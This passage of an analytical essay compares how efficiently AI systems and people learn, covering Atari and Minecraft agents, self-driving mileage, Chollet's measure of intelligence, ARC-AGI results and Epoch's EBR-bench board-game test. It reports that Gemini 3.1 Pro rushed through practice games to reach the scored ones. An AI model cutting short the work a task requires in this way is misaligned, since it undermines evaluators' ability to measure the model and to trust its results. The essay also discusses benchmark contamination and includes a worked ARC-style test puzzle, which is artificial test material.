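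Prior knowledge explains the difference between the two groups of games quite well. In the fast games, rewards come often enough to guide a beginner, and a program that starts with random weights can learn in two hours to outscore a person, so there is no human advantage to explain. In Private Eye, a person can guess what a detective should do, but a program pressing buttons at random will rarely find a reward to learn from. Rewarding exploration can partly substitute for this knowledge. Agent57, an earlier program that rewards itself for finding something new, eventually beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a larger Atari set, though it needed far more play.

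Another commenter on Knoche's essay suggests that people also plan in larger units. Someone who thinks "get the key, then find the door" has planned across hundreds of button presses in two steps, while most world models have to predict each small step.

### Minecraft from recordings

Finding a diamond in Minecraft is a harder test, because a player first has to gather wood, make a series of better tools and dig deep underground. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, the first program to find diamonds from scratch without human examples or a specially designed series of lessons. All of its training runs found a diamond within 100 million steps.

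Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, showed that its successor, Dreamer 4, could do this without playing the game during training. They trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, which included the players' mouse movements and key presses. Dreamer 4 first learned to predict what would appear on the screen next. It then learned to imitate the players and to recognise when they had completed a task. Finally, it practised inside its own predictions.

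The researchers then let Dreamer 4 play 1,000 one-hour games. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, but found a diamond in only 0.7%. An earlier program, which learned to imitate people from about 270,000 hours of video, seldom got further than making sticks. Dreamer 4 did far better with about a hundredth of the data, but still far worse than a person. It also had the help of a fixed list of instructions for which task to attempt next.

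The recordings amount to more than two years of play at three hours a day, and someone who had watched them all would surely find a diamond more than once in 140 hours. A person would also begin with some idea of trees, tools and digging. Hafner and colleagues tested whether such general knowledge helps by starting another program from Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on large amounts of text and images. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games, which was better than imitation from a random start but well below Dreamer 4. In this case, a detailed model of the game helped more than general knowledge of the real world.

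Most of what Dreamer 4 learned about that world came from watching. When it had all the video but the key presses for only 100 hours, its predictions of what an action would do were 85% to 100% as good as when it had all the key presses, depending on the measure. With key presses for only 10 hours, they were 53% to 75% as good. A teenager learning to drive is in a similar position, because after years in the passenger seat he or she has only to learn what the pedals and the wheel do. But the experiment tested how well the model predicts the game, which is easier than playing it.

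### Thirty hours and sixteen billion miles

Patel says in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Byrnes allows 30 hours, or 750 miles at 25 miles an hour.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). By late October, Alphabet's chief executive put the total above 300 million (观点新媒体, 2026, *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里*). Tesla has many more miles because it counts driving in its customers' cars, where a person watches the road and is ready to take over. Its total had passed 10 billion by 4 May and was growing by about 29 million a day in late April (每日新闻摘录, 2026, *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里*). At that rate, it would have reached about 16 billion by early December.

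A sixteen-year-old has been awake for roughly 90,000 hours. If the cars averaged 25 miles an hour, the comparison looks like this:

| Company | Miles | Hours of driving | Multiple of 30 hours' practice | Multiple of 16 waking years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 300 million | 12 million | 400,000 | 130 |
| Tesla | 16 billion | 640 million | 21 million | 7,000 |

Counting the teenager's earlier life therefore reduces the gap by a factor of 3,000. Patel says the companies have still needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data after this adjustment. Tesla's total fits his range, but Waymo's falls short unless one adds the tens of billions of miles its software has driven in simulation.

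But these totals count miles the cars drove after they already worked fairly well, so they don't measure how much driving the systems needed in order to learn. An hour on an empty road may also teach a network nothing. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, and at the start of that year it had reported only 20 million miles on public roads. Driving that far takes about nine times as many hours as a teenager has been awake. The area was easy to drive in, though, and Waymo had by then also simulated billions of miles.

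The cars also end up driving more safely than the teenager. According to Waymo's own figures, reported by Sataua, its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. New teenage drivers crash more than most drivers. Some of the extra data has therefore helped the cars reach a level of safety that few people ever reach, let alone after 30 hours.

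Waymo's cars can also fail where a beginner probably wouldn't. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into an active construction closure on a California freeway. Nobody was hurt, and three cars are a tiny part of a fleet that gives half a million rides a week. But the state had already restricted the company's freeway driving in May after similar incidents, and Waymo had made corrections before it resumed. Most people need to be told only once not to drive past the cones. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere.

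More miles of data haven't made Tesla's cars drive better than people. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said that safe unsupervised driving would take about 10 billion miles of data, but Tesla didn't immediately make its customers' cars fully driverless when the fleet passed that total. Its robotaxis had driven far fewer miles by then. 每日新闻摘录 reports that they had 14 accidents in about 800,000 miles in Austin up to February 2026, roughly four times the human rate. By 2 December the robotaxis had covered 10 million miles, though Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla didn't say whether this included supervised driving.

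Waymo has driven about a fiftieth of Tesla's miles and relies more on prior knowledge and on sensors other than cameras. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls its detailed maps a "powerful 'prior'" that lets the onboard computer focus on whatever is new. Laser and radar sensors measure distance and speed, so the network doesn't have to learn to estimate them from images alone. For unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, Waymo uses models that combine vision and language. The two companies differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison, but the contrast fits the pattern in the games, where a suitable prior greatly reduced the practice needed.

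### The computer in the car

Knoche thinks the onboard computer's limited memory explains much of the remaining gap. Leading language models run on groups of chips with over 1,100 gigabytes of memory, while Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes. That is enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, several thousand times fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. A small network needs more training data to compensate for its size.

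The Chinchilla formula, in which size and data contribute separately to a model's error, can be used to estimate how much more data a smaller network needs. With the corrected exponents, a network a third as large as the one that best balances size and data for the available computation needs about 6 times as much data to do equally well, and one a fifth as large needs more than 70 times as much. Below about a seventh of the size, the error due to size alone is above the target, so no amount of data is enough. These exponents come from text and may be different for driving, and it isn't public how far the networks in cars are from the best balance. But a small computer could plausibly multiply the data needed by ten or a hundred, and Knoche may be right that fully solving the problem will take better hardware in the car.

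Developers can get around part of this limit by training a large "teacher" network in a data centre and then training a small "student" network to copy its decisions, as Waymo does. The teacher can learn efficiently from scarce recordings of real driving and then produce as many examples as the student needs. Both companies also train their systems inside learned simulators, so the lack of a world model can't be what holds them back.

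The same gap exists in robotics. Patel observes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, whereas millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough to teach AI systems complex, open-ended tasks. The size of the onboard computer doesn't explain this gap, because an arm bolted to a laboratory bench can use a computer of any size.

### Byrnes's challenge

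To address the objection about starting points, Byrnes proposes a comparison in which a general learner gets eighteen years of varied experience before its 30 hours at the wheel. He argues that if any known algorithm could pass this test, somebody would already have used it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing. He also rejects in advance the replies that the resulting network would be too big for a car or too expensive to run.

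The fact that nobody has done it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because training on eighteen years of games, videos and books would be expensive and would produce a driver only about as good as a new teenager, which a company couldn't use for taxis. But researchers would have other reasons to try, since the same learner could presumably pick up many skills besides driving. It wouldn't need to fit in a car, because it could drive in a simulator or from a van full of servers. So limited onboard computing may explain why the cars on sale learn slowly, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's argument.

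Knoche concedes in his reply that his 60% guess was about a version of EfficientZero V2 with over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer. He allowed it two years of driving, which would be nearly 600 times as long as Byrnes's 30 hours if it ran without a break. On his estimate, then, even a learner with enough memory and a method that already works well on Atari would need several hundred times as much practice as a teenager. He also agrees that a few ideas are still missing, especially about how to train a world model whose knowledge carries over to new tasks, so he and Byrnes disagree largely about how new those ideas will have to be.

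## ARC puzzles: intelligence measured as learning from few examples

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, argues that skill alone is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence, because its developers can give it as much skill as they like through training data or built-in knowledge. He proposes measuring how efficiently a system gains skill. He therefore wouldn't conclude that a self-driving car is more intelligent than a teenager just because it drives better after hundreds of times as much practice.

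### How to buy a skill

In the 1970s many researchers expected a machine would have to plan, learn and revise its ideas to play chess well, because people do. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov mainly by searching through moves, and researchers learned very little about human thought from its success. Skill at chess is good evidence that a person learns well, but not that a machine does, since the machine may have reached the same level in another way.

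To show that data alone can produce skill, Chollet describes a program that stores every situation it has met along with the right response. In a new situation, it gives the response stored for the most similar one. With unlimited samples it could master any video game, because it would always have a nearly identical situation stored, but it would fail if the rules changed. In 2019 he thought deep-learning systems worked much like this. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. Once the public could play against it, players who weren't champions found within days strategies that reliably defeated it.

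Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", after allowing for its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising.

### The parts of the formula

In outline, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet averages this over the courses of training the system might go through, and then over all the tasks in the scope, with more weight on the tasks we value more. Like Solomonoff, he measures information by the length of programs. A task's solution here means the shortest program that does the task well enough.

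- Priors are the share of the solution that the learner has at the start.
- Experience is the share that training offers it. A sample counts only if it is relevant and tells the learner something new, so a repeat costs nothing to a learner that took it in the first time.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share that someone would still have to add if they had the learner's initial knowledge and the simplest program that handles every training example.

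Suppose the two training examples are −0.75, labeled "no", and 0.15, labeled "yes". One of the simplest rules that fit them is that positive numbers are "yes", but this rule fails if −0.1 is also a "yes". A learner that kept both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would get −0.1 right. The bound for a learner with a finite set of rules doesn't cover this risk, because it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

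Suppose a solution is 100 bits long and three learners all reach a skill of 1. Learner A starts with 40 of the bits and absorbs the other 60 as soon as it sees them. If the generalisation difficulty is 0.3, A scores 0.3 / (0.4 + 0.6), or 0.3. Learner B also starts with 40 bits, but it forgets the other 60 the first time and has to see them again, so its experience is 1.2 and its score is about 0.19. Learner C's developer gave it 90 of the bits in advance. Its priors and experience also add up to 1, but it has much less left to generalise. If the difficulty for C is 0.03, it scores a tenth as much as A.

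Developers who supply enormous amounts of data face the same obstacle. As the training examples come to cover nearly every situation, the simplest program that fits them contains more and more of the solution, and the difficulty falls toward zero.

This formula penalises pretraining less than one might expect. Pretraining ends before the task begins, so whatever it taught the model belongs to the priors. But only knowledge that helps with the task counts, and Chollet notes that his measure hardly penalises a large system for knowing irrelevant things. Training on trillions of tokens of law and cookery barely lowers a model's measured intelligence on a new puzzle. So even by Chollet's standard, we can't judge a model's intelligence from the size of its training set. We would need to know whether the training covered anything like the task, and nobody can calculate that exactly, just as nobody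 can calculate Legg and Hutter's K.

### Discovery or stipulation?

Chollet wants a definition of intelligence that gives researchers a useful target, and he doesn't claim it is the "one true" definition, so by his own account it is a stipulation. Behind it is the factual claim that a machine's skill at one task often fails to carry over to others, which the record of chess and Go programs supports. But people can accept that claim without reserving the word "intelligence" for efficiency, as Legg and Hutter's definition shows.

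The definition gives odd results in extreme cases. A machine built already able to run any hospital, laboratory or army would score close to zero because it would have nothing to learn. Chollet accepts this consequence, but most people would call the machine extremely intelligent.

After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, because he could work out a problem while it was in front of him. He had kept his in-task efficiency but lost most of his ability to add to what he knew. Nothing in Chollet's formula determines which of the two matters more.

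*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. Chollet's arguments support roughly the second, weaker claim.

He also describes general intelligence as a spectrum, tied to a range of tasks, rather than something a system either has or lacks. He thinks people are quite specialised. For example, we can find a nearly shortest route through a few points on a map by eye, but when asked for the longest route, we do worse than a very simple rule.

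### A puzzle worked through

Chollet designed ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to test for this kind of efficiency. Its first version has 1,000 puzzles, each with its own rule. The test-taker sees about three examples of the rule turning one coloured grid into another, and then has to apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only the knowledge that some psychologists think people are born with: that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry.

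Here is a small puzzle modelled on one in Chollet's paper. R is a red square, B is a blue one and a dot is an empty one.

```
First demonstration

R . . . B .     becomes     . . . R B .

Second demonstration

. . B .                     . . B .
. . . .         becomes     . . R .
. . . .                     . . . .
. . R .                     . . . .

Test

. . . . . . .
B B . . . . R   becomes     ?
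. . . . . . .
```

1. After the first demonstration, the rule might be "move red three squares to the right", "put red in the fourth column" or "move red toward blue until they touch".
2. In the second, red moves up two squares and stays in the third column. This eliminates the first two rules.
3. In the test, red therefore moves left and stops beside the blue pair, and the middle row becomes B B R followed by four dots.

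The test grid has 21 squares and ARC uses ten colours, so there are 10²¹ possible answers of that size. For each one, there is a rule that produces it and agrees with both demonstrations. People never consider most of these rules, because they see the blue squares as one object that stays put and the red square as something that moves. Their prior determines their answer more than the demonstrations do, as it does for the person who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10.

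### How the first two versions fell

Chollet wrote in 2019 that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to approach ARC. In a contest the next year, the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the demonstrations. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests, describes later results in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Language models that answered immediately did badly, no matter how much text they had been trained on. In 2024 a method that briefly trains a network further on each puzzle's own demonstrations reached 53.5%. Around the same time, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also made rapid progress.

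A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about five minutes each, up from 30 seconds in the first version. The best score in that year's contest was 24%, at 20 cents a puzzle (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). On 4 December 2026, the foundation announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won with 91.25% and that four teams had passed 85% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Chen's system ran offline and was scored on hidden puzzles (EconoTimes, *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026).

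Some of the smaller systems learned from very little data. ARC Prize describes CompressARC, a network that trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solved between 20% and 34% of the first version's puzzles and about 4% of the second's. The Tiny Recursive Model, with about 7 million parameters, solved roughly 45% and 8%. In the 2026 contest, Faisal reports, a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. These systems had priors too, since their designers chose networks suited to coloured grids, but none of them needed to train on trillions of tokens, so pretraining evidently isn't the only way to do well at ARC.

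The foundation suspects that the leading models had practised. One of Google's Gemini 3 models correctly named the colours that ARC's code numbers stand for, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the code. A developer can also have a model write new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on its successful reasoning, millions of times. A puzzle that looks new to a person may then be close to one the model has already solved, and would count as easy by Chollet's formula.

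### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. Each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid, and the player can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to experiment, work out what the objects do, guess what counts as winning and carry out a plan. The designers left out numbers, letters, familiar objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". The game changes only when the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

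The foundation judges players by how few actions they need the first time they see a game. For each level, the score is

(human actions / AI actions)²

If the human figure is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. If it takes 20, it scores 25%, rather than the 50% it would score without the square. (In official tests the AI wouldn't reach 100 actions, because the foundation stops it after five times the human figure.) Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. An AI that finishes only the first three, with as few actions as people, scores 6/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions on each, it scores 10%.

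An AI can therefore have some ability and still score very low. One that finished the first level of every five-level game in three times the human number of actions would score only about 0.7%. But the first levels are meant to be easy, and players who press keys at random sometimes finish them.

### Which human?

At first the human figure for each level came from the second-best of about ten people who had tried the game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists two problems with this. At least one level forced players to make an early choice without knowing its effect, and the standard was so strict that one unlucky choice could ruin a player's score on that level, however well they played afterwards. And because no level could score above 100%, a player who missed the standard on one level fell short of 100% overall, even after beating it by a wide margin on all the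 others. Squaring lowered scores further. If an ordinary player needed one and a half times as many actions as the second-best, they would have scored 44%.

The foundation now uses the median player on each level and lets a level count for up to 115%. The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so they don't explain the rapid progress that came later.

Even the median player is better than the typical participant, because the median covers only people who completed the level. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. In the records for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. Everyone who tried one particular game finished it, but only 2 of 14 people finished another. Many participants may have given up, since half of the unsuccessful attempts in the whole study lasted less than six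 minutes.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

The table gives scores on private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. The standard set-up keeps only the model's visible replies from one move to the next. The provider's set-up also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the record when it gets too long.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Provider's set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
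| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four at launch | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In May, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called July's score of 7.8% "scandalous" for a model so good at mathematics and code.

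Part of the problem was memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's scores tripled when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level in the standard set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with these settings.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, raised the same model's score further. Their software makes a model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened in the game so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with this software and 13% without it, using the same weights. The public games are easier than the private ones, and the researchers reran the games with lower scores and kept the better result.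 Still, the result suggests that the model could already infer rules and plan, but didn't do so systematically unless made to.

The method resembles EMPA, which also tested theories of a game and used the best one as a simulator. But EMPA's designers had to supply a language for describing games, while a language model can write its theory in ordinary code.

GPT-6 Astra took a similar approach without such help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how it invented a compact notation for each game, with symbols for objects, rules and planned moves. At its maximum reasoning effort in the provider's set-up, it scored 98.6% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. On average it needed about half as many. (The 99.9% came from a run at a slightly lower effort.)

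### What counted as an example

ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually needs about as few actions as people do. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need far more exploration than a person. At least in these games, then, inefficient training has produced models with very good in-task efficiency. In the EMPA experiments, a deep-learning program that started from random weights was more than 100 times less efficient than people on most of the games. Astra also learned by deep learning, but it had a great deal of training before it started each game.

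The score counts only actions, so a model can use any amount of computation between moves without lowering its score. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. Participants in the human study received about $13 for each game they tried. Computation replaces experience, as it does with AlphaZero's simulated positions, though here the AI needs less experience than a person.

Comparing action counts may also overstate the AI's advantage. Participants earned $5 for each game they finished, however many actions they took, and had 90 minutes for the whole session, so it made sense for them to press a few keys and see what happened. They would probably have used fewer actions if they had been paid to save them, so Astra's two-to-one advantage doesn't show that it learns twice as well.

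### How much depends on the set-up

GPT-6 Astra's best score was 37 percentage points higher with the provider's set-up than with the standard one. ARC Prize keeps the standard set-up because it treats every company's model alike, and because ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should manage with its own notes. But the human participants, unlike a model in the standard set-up, didn't have to forget the reasoning behind each move once they had made it. The provider's set-up is therefore closer to the conditions that people played under, which makes 99.9% the better figure for comparing Astra with them. Memory also affected the score more than reasoning effort did, since Astra scored 96.7% with the provider's set-up even at its lowest reasoning setting.

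Zeng and colleagues' software is harder to accept as part of the model, because its designers knew what the games were like and told the model how to approach them. The foundation warns that a developer can raise scores this way without making the model better at anything else. In one of its tests, specialised software raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

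### Practice on similar games

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many games of this kind GPT-6 Astra was trained on. To limit the benefit of such training, the foundation made the private games different from the public ones, and required each game to differ from the others and from existing video games. But a developer who had seen the 25 public games could use a model to generate thousands more. The foundation also admits a small risk that private games leak when it tests a commercial model, because the model runs on the company's computers.

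The contest held for outside teams avoids leaks, since entrants submit systems that run offline on a separate set of hidden games. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. In this entry, an openly available language model tests its guesses about the rules with short runs of actions and records in files which guesses it has confirmed or ruled out. Its weights don't change in response to the test games, so it learns each game only while playing it. These results make it unlikely that leaks explain most of the progress, but they don't rule out practice on similar games, because entrants deliberately prepare for this kind of game.

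Under Chollet's formula, how much the score means depends on what Astra learned from that practice. If it learned the rules of games much like the hidden ones, the task became easier and the score means less. If it instead learned how to explore an unfamiliar system, there is less reason to discount the score. Chollet says a test shouldn't discount people's inborn strategies for learning, because they are part of the intelligence it is meant to measure. It would be odd to discount the same strategies in a machine because it acquired them from data. The people in the study also had prior knowledge, and experiments with redrawn video games have shown how much people rely on general assumptions about games.

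### Two tests that people won

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum devised the Number Game in the 1990s. In it, a hidden rule picks out some of the numbers from 1 to 100, and players see one or more numbers that fit the rule and judge which others do. Researchers who compared people with language models on this game in 2025 found that people generalised from a single example, while the models needed more. The models also relied more on mathematical rules, whereas people sometimes judged by how close the numbers were, expecting 17 to fit if 16 did.

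A single example contains very little evidence, though. Suppose someone draws 16 at random from the numbers that fit the rule. Fifty of the numbers are even, and six are powers of two (leaving out 1). The chance of drawing 16 is therefore 1/6 under "powers of two" and 1/50 under "even numbers", so the example favours powers of two by about 8 to 1. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the odds are about 4,800 to 1. With only one number, a player's answer depends largely on which rules seemed natural beforehand. The study therefore shows that models from 2025 or earlier had different priors from people, or were more cautious, but it is weaker evidence that they drew worse conclusions from what they saw.

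AutumnBench, which Warrier and colleagues introduced in October 2025, resembles ARC-AGI-3 more closely. A player first explores a small grid world without a goal. The player must then predict a hidden part of a sequence, plan how to reach a given state, or notice when a rule has changed. The benchmark has 43 worlds with three such tests each, and 517 people did better on it than three leading models of that year. Giving the models more computation helped in only some worlds.

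These models were about a year older than GPT-6 Astra, and even the models of March 2026 scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so the AutumnBench results don't show how Astra would do. But AutumnBench tests how well a player understands the world as a whole, which ARC-AGI-3 largely leaves out, since a player can win a game after learning only the rules needed to win it.

### Closed worlds

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a definite goal that its designers chose. A model that works out the rules can plan the rest of the game with confidence. In most jobs, other people react unpredictably, the evidence is noisy, and it may be unclear what would count as success. The test also covers only a model's first encounter with each game, so it doesn't show whether the model gets better over weeks of repeated play.

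ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress toward generalisation, but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and 135 small games cover very few of those skills. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas.

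## Teaching a trained system one more skill

On most levels of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person, but playing the games did not change its weights. To give a model a lasting skill, developers usually train it further. At that stage, people's head start no longer explains much, because the model has already read far more than any person does.

### Hundreds of experts for one skill

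Much of Patel's evidence in *The data black hole at the center of AI* comes from Mercor and Surge, companies that hire professionals to produce training data. They advertise for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers who write realistic securities filings, and consultants who write template market research. Patel says teaching each skill takes at least hundreds of these experts, who produce examples, explain their reasoning and write grading rubrics. The industry already earns billions of dollars a year.

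The model also makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

These figures show what developers buy, which may be more than a model needs. Patel doesn't say how well a model would do with five experts, or fifty. A company with millions of customers wants a model that can handle every kind of old document, whereas an office worker who has taken a short course only needs to handle the ones in her office, and can ask a colleague for help. The comparison with learning a new programming language is also less one-sided than it looks. If leading models often pick up a new notation from one example, as Knoche observes, they may be able to use a new language after reading its manual, without further training.

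Still, developers wouldn't pay hundreds of experts if a handful did nearly as well, and no employer needs hundreds of teachers to train a new recruit.

### What a model learns from one attempt

The repeated attempts belong to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. It is easiest when a program can check the result, as with code that must pass tests or a maths problem with a known answer. Patel mentions a method called GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. One round goes like this:

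1. The model makes several attempts at the same task, choosing its words partly at random so that the attempts differ.
2. A checking program gives each attempt a 1 if it succeeds and a 0 if it fails.
3. The method subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the weights to make every token in an above-average attempt more probable, and every token in a below-average one less probable.

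Suppose 2 of 16 attempts succeed. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each success gets about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all 16 fail, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing. If the model solves a task once in a thousand tries, a group of 16 has only a 1.6% chance of containing a success. If experts' demonstrations first raise the model's success rate to 10%, that chance rises to 81%. This is why Patel says a model must already have some chance of finding the solution, and why developers pay for demonstrations as well as computers.

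Even when some attempts succeed, each result carries little information. If the chance of success is p, a verdict of right or wrong gives on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is one bit if success and failure are equally likely, 0.54 bits if the model succeeds one time in eight, and 0.011 if it succeeds one time in a thousand. A thousand attempts at the hardest of these tasks therefore yield about 11 bits, less than a computer uses to store two letters. Each attempt may be tens of thousands of tokens long, and the verdict doesn't identify which of them mattered. A successful attempt may include several wrong turns, and GRPO makes those more probable too. Only over many attempts do the useful steps stand out, because they appear more often in successes than in failures.

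A teacher who says "you used last year's tax rate" identifies the mistake and how to fix it. Experts can give a model similarly specific feedback. A rubric with 20 yes-or-no items could give up to 20 bits per attempt. A 1,000-token demonstration carries about 1,000 bits if each token is as hard for the model to predict as a coin toss, though many of those bits will be about wording rather than the skill.

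Patel's argument doesn't depend on whether we count the model's attempts as samples, because the experts' work comes from outside the model either way. One could leave the attempts out, since the model makes them itself, as AlphaZero makes its own games. Patel describes reinforcement learning in much this way, as using computation to produce good training data.

### Ten playthroughs of a board game

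Employees also get better by doing a job repeatedly. In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether AI models do too. The model plays Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which the player explores a wilderness and uses cards to overcome obstacles. Epoch chose the game because it needs little spatial reasoning and is obscure enough that models probably haven't memorised it. The part that Epoch uses has 21 objectives and takes an experienced player two to four hours. Mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs.

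Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes the original test. Each model received the rulebook, a card database and a map, and played the game 10 or 30 times. Only the last fifth of its playthroughs counted, so it could use the others to experiment. Its weights didn't change, so it had to rely on notes and on summaries of its earlier play. EBR-bench therefore tests whether a model's in-task efficiency is good enough for it to gain a skill without further training.

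GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs. The newest models outscored those of a year earlier only because they started at a higher level.

Their main weakness was managing "fatigue". The player has a deck of 24 cards, and an in-game day ends when the deck runs out. Hostile creatures and obstacles remove cards from it. Epoch's figures fit a formula in which each round uses one card plus the fatigue, so a day lasts 24 / (1 + fatigue) rounds.

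| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The models also experimented too little. The best deck might allow twice the score of the worst, and there are 32 basic types to try, but Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many decks as some older models. In some runs Gemini 3.1 Pro ended its last four practice games as fast as it could, to get to the ones that counted. A guide containing an experienced player's advice raised scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so the models' own poor notes weren't the whole problem. (A more detailed guide later helped more.)

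In July, Epoch's only human comparison was one experienced player, who had recently completed 20 of the 21 objectives and described from memory how an expert plays. This comparison shows roughly what long practice can achieve, but not how fast people improve. Epoch guessed that beginners would score between 0 and 8, so the models may have started ahead of most of them.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a better comparison from July and August. The fifteen human players came from the researchers' networks, and some already knew the game. They could play it ten times through a text interface like the one the models used. They earned $30 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores. Two dropped out early. The best human score so far is a perfect 21.

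For a person, Epoch measures learning as the best score in the last two playthroughs minus the best in the first two. For a model, it compares a run of ten playthroughs with a separate run of only two, in which the model is told that both count. People knew their early playthroughs didn't count, which may exaggerate their improvement, although Epoch saw nobody treat them as throwaways.

In July, outside auditors praised the game but warned that the set-up might hide some of the models' ability to learn. Models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch declined because it regards keeping good notes as part of the ability. GPT-5.5 also completed nearly three more objectives when the software condensed its history at 250,000 tokens than when the software did so only once the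 model's memory was almost full.

GPT-6 Astra then achieved a perfect score on over half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page summarising that researcher's reports. Astra had found a card that let it avoid most of the difficulties of fatigue and travel. The best human player had used the same card, but earlier models had never fully exploited it. Epoch banned the card on 22 September so that the test would measure learning in general rather than the discovery of one trick. Finding the trick was impressive, but Astra could have spotted it while reading the cards, so it isn't clear evidence of learning from practice. The ban also makes comparison with people harder, because they played when the card was legal.

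When the auditors reported, practice had not measurably improved the models' scores. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two or three. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Google released Neon in November, less than five months after Epoch had found no improvement.

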